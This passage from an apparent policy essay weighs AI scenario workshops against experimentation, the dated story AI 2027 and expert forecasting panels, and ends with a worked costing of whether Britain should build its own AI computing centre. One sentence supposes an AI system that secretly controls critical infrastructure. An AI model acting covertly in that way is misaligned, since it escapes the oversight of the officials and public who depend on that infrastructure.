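GO-Science has said it wants a stronger understanding of AI across government, more robust policy options, and a government better able to anticipate and regulate the technology. It could test the first two with the measurements above. It also wants departments to treat the scenarios as a shared baseline, which is easy to check but may be hard to achieve. The European Environment Agency's review describes a Dutch planning project whose participants interpreted the same axes in three contradictory ways and carried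 on anyway. GO-Science could ask ten departments what an AI system with a capability score of 3 could do in their field, and check whether their answers agree.

The closest AI studies don't measure whether participants make better decisions when they return to work. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), for example, studied *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players explore possible AI futures, by drawing on the experience of the people who run it. That experience can show how players behave in an imagined AI race.

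*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard before and after a public event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that it should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The event was not a scenario workshop and the survey had no control group, but it shows that a short questionnaire can detect a change in beliefs about AI, so the organisers of scenario workshops have little excuse for not using one. The survey can't show whether the audience became better informed or was merely persuaded, because nobody knows the true risk.

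No published study seems to have measured whether an AI scenario workshop improved its participants' decisions. The nearest evidence, from experiments in transport and fisheries, is modestly encouraging. People who consider several futures pay more attention to bad outcomes and choose options they can change later. This may well carry over to AI. The experiments don't support the claim that scenarios help most when the world is most turbulent, because none of them compared a calm subject with a turbulent one. People need more help when uncertainty is greater, but that doesn't mean a workshop can provide it.

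### Which objections survive

The defence works best against the complaint that AI moves too fast. If a workshop has taught managers to write exit clauses and watch for changes, it doesn't matter much that a chatbot in one of the stories is out of date. But only those who took part learn this. The experts who argued over GO-Science's first set of scenarios may have learned a good deal, while an official who downloaded it in 2025 got only the finished stories, including the mistaken low end. Chermack and colleagues raise a similar worry about companies that leave their climate scenarios to consultants and so learn less themselves.

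It helps less with sudden breaks. Practice in imagining unpleasant futures is probably useful when an unexpected one arrives, and the fishery experiment gives some support for this. But according to the European Environment Agency's review, managers may reject scenarios describing threats to which they have no workable response. Most officials would have none for an AI system that secretly controls critical infrastructure.

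The defence that scenarios are not predictions does little to address the problem that AI capability drives the other uncertainties. If all four scenarios run along one scale from "less AI" to "more AI", participants will come away thinking that the amount of AI is the only thing worth asking about.

The defence strengthens the objection about technical knowledge, because if a workshop's real product is a changed mind, a mistake about AI ends up in the minds of decision-makers. A group meeting in autumn 2023 might have watched an early AI agent get stuck in a loop and fail to finish a simple task. The demonstration would have been accurate and memorable, but a poor guide to the next three years. The participants could still have revised their assumptions, changed their plans and left with a shared picture of AI, and so appeared to pass the first two tests to anyone who didn't check that picture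 against the evidence. People who have learned a lesson together may not notice that it needs correcting, whereas a reader with an outdated report can download the new one.

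## Would the alternatives cope any better?

A department that gives up scenario workshops still has to plan for AI. It could experiment with AI systems and adjust as it learns, plan around a single detailed story about how AI will develop, or repeatedly ask a panel of experts for probabilities. One supporter of the experimental approach thinks AI has made scenario planning obsolete.

### The case for giving up on scenarios

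In IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023), Stefan Michel, who teaches at the Swiss business school, argues that scenario planning works best with one critical uncertainty, such as the oil price, because different prices create different futures. But AI, he says, interacts with many other technologies. Michel listed 24, from quantum computing to wearable devices, and had ChatGPT-4 calculate how many ways they could combine. It gave 16,777,239. He concludes that scenario planning no longer works because nobody can follow that many interactions.

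This number is slightly wrong. Each technology can be in or out of a group, so 24 technologies form 2 to the power of 24, or 16,777,216, possible groups. Groups are also the wrong thing to count, because very few of them are real interactions that a planner needs to follow. Only 276 of them are pairs, and some of those, such as blockchain and wearable devices, have little to do with each other.

Scenario teams don't try to follow every combination of uncertainties. The 27 uncertainties behind GO-Science's first set of scenarios would make more than 134 million combinations by Michel's method, and the team narrowed these to five stories. A team can choose badly, but a longer list of technologies isn't evidence that it has. Wack's first scenarios in France already crossed two uncertainties, so Shell's planners weren't limited to the oil price.

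Michel's stronger argument is that interacting technologies can produce results nobody could foresee from current trends. This problem of unnamed discontinuities would remain even if he listed only three technologies.

His alternative is continuous learning, guided by six principles: educate, embrace, execute, evolve, explore and evaluate. An organisation might train its staff, let them try AI on real work, keep what helps and then test again. For many decisions this is better than a workshop. A company that wants software for drafting letters will learn more from trying three products for a month and cancelling two than from writing four scenarios for 2030. The call-centre official's quarterly test is this kind of experiment.

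But experiments help only if the organisation can stop cheaply and gets the results before it has to commit. A health service that trains too few radiologists may not discover the shortage for ten years, and then needs many more years to correct it. A trial also tests only the AI systems that exist when it starts, so if it lasts a year, its results describe systems that are already far behind. Michel writes that companies need strategies that can change as quickly as AI. That is good advice for a company buying software, but not for one deciding where to build a power station.

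### One story with dates

A single-timeline scenario describes one future in detail. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over more and more of its research. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and later added a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

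Intuitive logics teams usually insist that they are not making predictions, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues give predictive accuracy as their goal. Their scenario includes many details that readers can check. In their version of mid-2025, AI agents make substantial changes to code and sometimes save days of work, but they are unreliable and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. The fictional company OpenBrain then builds data centres for a model that takes 200 times as much computation to train as GPT-4, and its competitors are three to nine months behind.

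Kokotajlo had already published one such scenario in August 2021, a story about the years to 2026 that anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the publication date could have taken it for a slightly garbled history.

One success is weak evidence, because many people write about the future of AI and readers remember those who were right. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) makes the same point about a lecturer who became famous for predicting a war between the United States and Iran. Most of his hundreds of other predictions were wrong or still unresolved. *AI 2027* is easier to judge because its authors grade their own predictions and publish the misses.

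Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the grading to estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the story, then stretch or shrink the remaining timeline to match. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At the 65% pace they measured in February 2026, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead. GO-Science's scenarios can't be adjusted this way because they contain few dated events before 2028.

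However, stretching the timeline assumes that everything in the story speeds up or slows down together. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the story's. But in the story the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, and that had not happened. Revenue was ahead of the story, which had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion. An average of these is of little use to a planner who mainly cares about China.

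The authors have also changed their expectations repeatedly. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks the median date that Kokotajlo, the group's founder, gives for AGI or the runaway progress around it. His median was 2027 when work on *AI 2027* began in summer 2024, 2028 when the group published it, and December 2030 by January 2026.

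Then the dates began to move closer again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that does research better without people than the best human researchers do without AI.

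They changed their minds mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given this less than a 4% chance.

These revisions are honest, and a workshop that met in 2023 would have done well to make some. But a ministry that followed Kokotajlo's median would have pushed its plans back by more than two years during 2025 and then hurried to bring them forward again. AI also progresses rapidly in both endings of his story, so planners can't use either to test what happens to a plan if progress slows. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but that it would more likely than not come later, and in November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings.

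### A panel that keeps forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, gives probabilities for many outcomes instead of describing one future. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it surveys its members every month about AI's future capabilities, use and effects. Respondents to *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts (63 of them computer scientists and 60 economists), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

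*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that asking the same people repeatedly, rather than a new sample each time, may help separate real changes of mind from noise and show which experts respond best to new evidence.

The panel doesn't repeat its questions every month, though. Each survey covers different subjects, such as science, robotics or security. The second survey began on 18 August 2025 and the tenth on 16 June 2026, so a new one started about every five and a half weeks. But the Forecasting Research Institute didn't repeat a question until the eighth survey, whose results it published in June 2026. It had first asked that question in the summer of 2025. A department that relied on one of these forecasts could therefore have waited most of a year for an update, by which time the forecast would have been almost as old as some scenario sets.

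Automation could shorten this wait. In September the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks almost in real time. A department could presumably use this method to get daily forecasts on its own questions, though deciding what to ask is harder than getting the answers.

Forecasters can answer only questions whose results somebody can later check. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) describes replacing a vague idea with several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index. This costs more, and some ideas, such as AI "disempowering humanity", remain ambiguous. The panel has forecast the construction of very large data centres, but it can't tell a minister whether to build one, because that also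 depends on what the country needs, what else the money could buy and how much risk voters will accept.

Organisations that forecast professionally often miss the important question. Mouynes graded 135 year-ahead outlooks that banks, political-risk firms and other institutions published over a decade. Only 16% named the event that later moved markets, and only three outlooks explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio. This suggests that even an accurate panel would be of little use to a client who asked about the wrong event. The outlooks are not evidence against the panel's numbers, because they mostly listed themes without probabilities.

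### The same four tests

The table compares the three alternatives with an intuitive logics workshop on the objections that AI raises.

| Method | Ageing | Expertise | Capability drives the rest | Sudden breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive logics workshop | The low end of capability goes out of date first, often unnoticed | Needs AI specialists for a few early tasks | Two axes may turn out to be one | Participants tend to leave them out |
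| Continuous experiment | Each new trial can use current systems | Staff learn by using released systems | Shows how far use lags behind capability in one organisation | Reveals a break only after it happens |
| Single dated story | Readers can measure how far it is off | Needs a few very good specialists | Most events follow from capability | Describes one break month by month |
| Forecasting panel | Each answer ages until somebody asks again | Hundreds of experts, who have still underestimated AI | Can estimate how much capability matters | Covers only breaks that somebody asks about |

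All three alternatives cope better with ageing, mainly because somebody expects to update them. A workshop team could also update its scenarios, so the problem is partly how organisations use scenarios rather than the scenarios themselves.

The panel has an advantage in separating capability from everything else. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, members made separate forecasts for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one in which it progresses rapidly. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. American life expectancy in 2100 would be 85 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Yet for most groups and speeds of progress, forecasts of global life satisfaction in 2040 were between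 about 5.5 and 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.44 now.

A workshop could use such answers to choose its second axis. If the experts are right, malaria deaths would be a poor choice to pair with capability, because they mostly depend on it, while life satisfaction would vary for other reasons. Many of the forecasters also thought that poverty and weak health systems would limit what AI-discovered treatments could do, so a workshop might use those as driving forces.

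None of the methods deals well with sudden breaks. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 even top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. Catastrophes are even harder to forecast, because for many years nobody may be able to tell a good forecast from a bad one. The panel's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. If none happens by then, that number will look reasonable, but so would 5%. Unlike a probability or GO-Science's brief account of Take-Off, a story like *AI 2027* at least describes what people might see in the months before a break.

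### Letting scenarios ask and forecasts answer

In his proposal for Convergence Analysis, Katzke uses scenarios to help planners find the right questions to forecast, then uses the forecasts to help them decide which scenarios deserve more weight.

A team should find the one or two events in a scenario that would change its decision and ask a panel for the probability of each, not of the whole scenario. A story with ten events is less likely than any one of them, and its details could inflate the panel's estimate, as with Tetlock's experts. The workshop can still avoid probabilities, as intuitive logics requires, because the forecasting starts after the stories are finished.

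Expert interviews can also produce good questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, researchers asked experts which earlier events would most change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from the answer to each question. On average, the questions about 2030 from the interviews were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Eight people is a small sample, and popular questions are an easy standard to beat. Still, if a team already knows which outcome it fears, a few interviews might produce its questions faster than a workshop would. A workshop is more useful when the team doesn't yet know what could go wrong.

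Whoever writes the questions has to be careful to separate cause from correlation. Suppose a panel expects British companies to use more AI if the government builds a computing centre. The centre might cause the increase, or the government might be more likely to build one when AI companies are already doing well. Alexander warns that ordinary conditional forecasts mix up these two explanations. About a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so a department shouldn't yet leave conditional questions to the cheapest AI forecaster.

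### Should a government build its own computing centre?

Suppose the British government has to decide how to supply its researchers and public services with AI computing for the next ten years. It can rent capacity from foreign companies, build a data centre and fill it with chips now, or build only the site and power connection and rent capacity until it needs its own chips.

In a workshop, participants look for futures in which each choice would be a mistake. If AI disappoints, as in Slow Burn, a full-sized centre might stand half empty. In Take-Off, an American partnership controls access to the best systems, which suggests that foreign suppliers might cut Britain off. The government can turn this danger into a question for a panel: what is the chance that Britain's public bodies lose access to American cloud computing for at least a year before 2037?

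The costs in the table are invented. They cover all ten years, include the harm from any interruption and ignore that chips go out of date. The last three columns show the average cost for each of three possible answers from the panel.

| Option | Supply continues | Supply stops | 5% chance it stops | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | £2bn | £7bn | £2.25bn | £3bn | £4.5bn |
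| Build the site, rent for now | £2.4bn | £3.8bn | £2.47bn | £2.68bn | £3.1bn |
| Build the site and buy the chips | £3bn | £3bn | £3bn | £3bn | £3bn |

Renting is cheapest if the chance is below 11%, and buying the chips at once is cheapest if it is above 43%. In between, the government should build the site and wait. The panel therefore doesn't need to be very precise, since 15% and 35% lead to the same decision. Superforecasters may also do better on this question than on questions about AI capability, because it is largely about relations between governments, and they earned their reputation on questions of that kind. (Ten years is a long time even for them.)

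The stories can also show that the table is wrong. In Open Frontier, a conflict disrupts the supply of chips. If the same crisis stopped both rented computing and chip sales, the government would own a building with no chips to put in it, and the middle option would cost £7.4 billion instead of £3.8 billion. So the panel also needs to be asked how likely it is that Britain couldn't buy chips if it lost access to rented computing. If the chance of losing access is 20%, the middle option stops being the cheapest when that probability is above 44%.

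Nobody looking at a chart of computing prices would think to ask this, or the third question of whether American developers would let Britain run their best models on its own machines. If they wouldn't, a centre full of chips might have only older or weaker models to run, and £3 billion would be too low an estimate for the last option left when supply stops.

The other methods can fill some of the remaining gaps. As Michel would recommend, the government could rent a small amount of computing for a few months to learn what its departments use. That would help it decide how big a centre it needs, but would not help it assess the risk of losing supply.

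A story with specific dates helps with the timing. If the site takes three years to build, it won't open until the end of 2029, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake human researchers in 2027. Any dispute over access might then start before the site is built. To prepare for that, the government could put a first batch of chips in an existing British data centre, which was not among its original three options.
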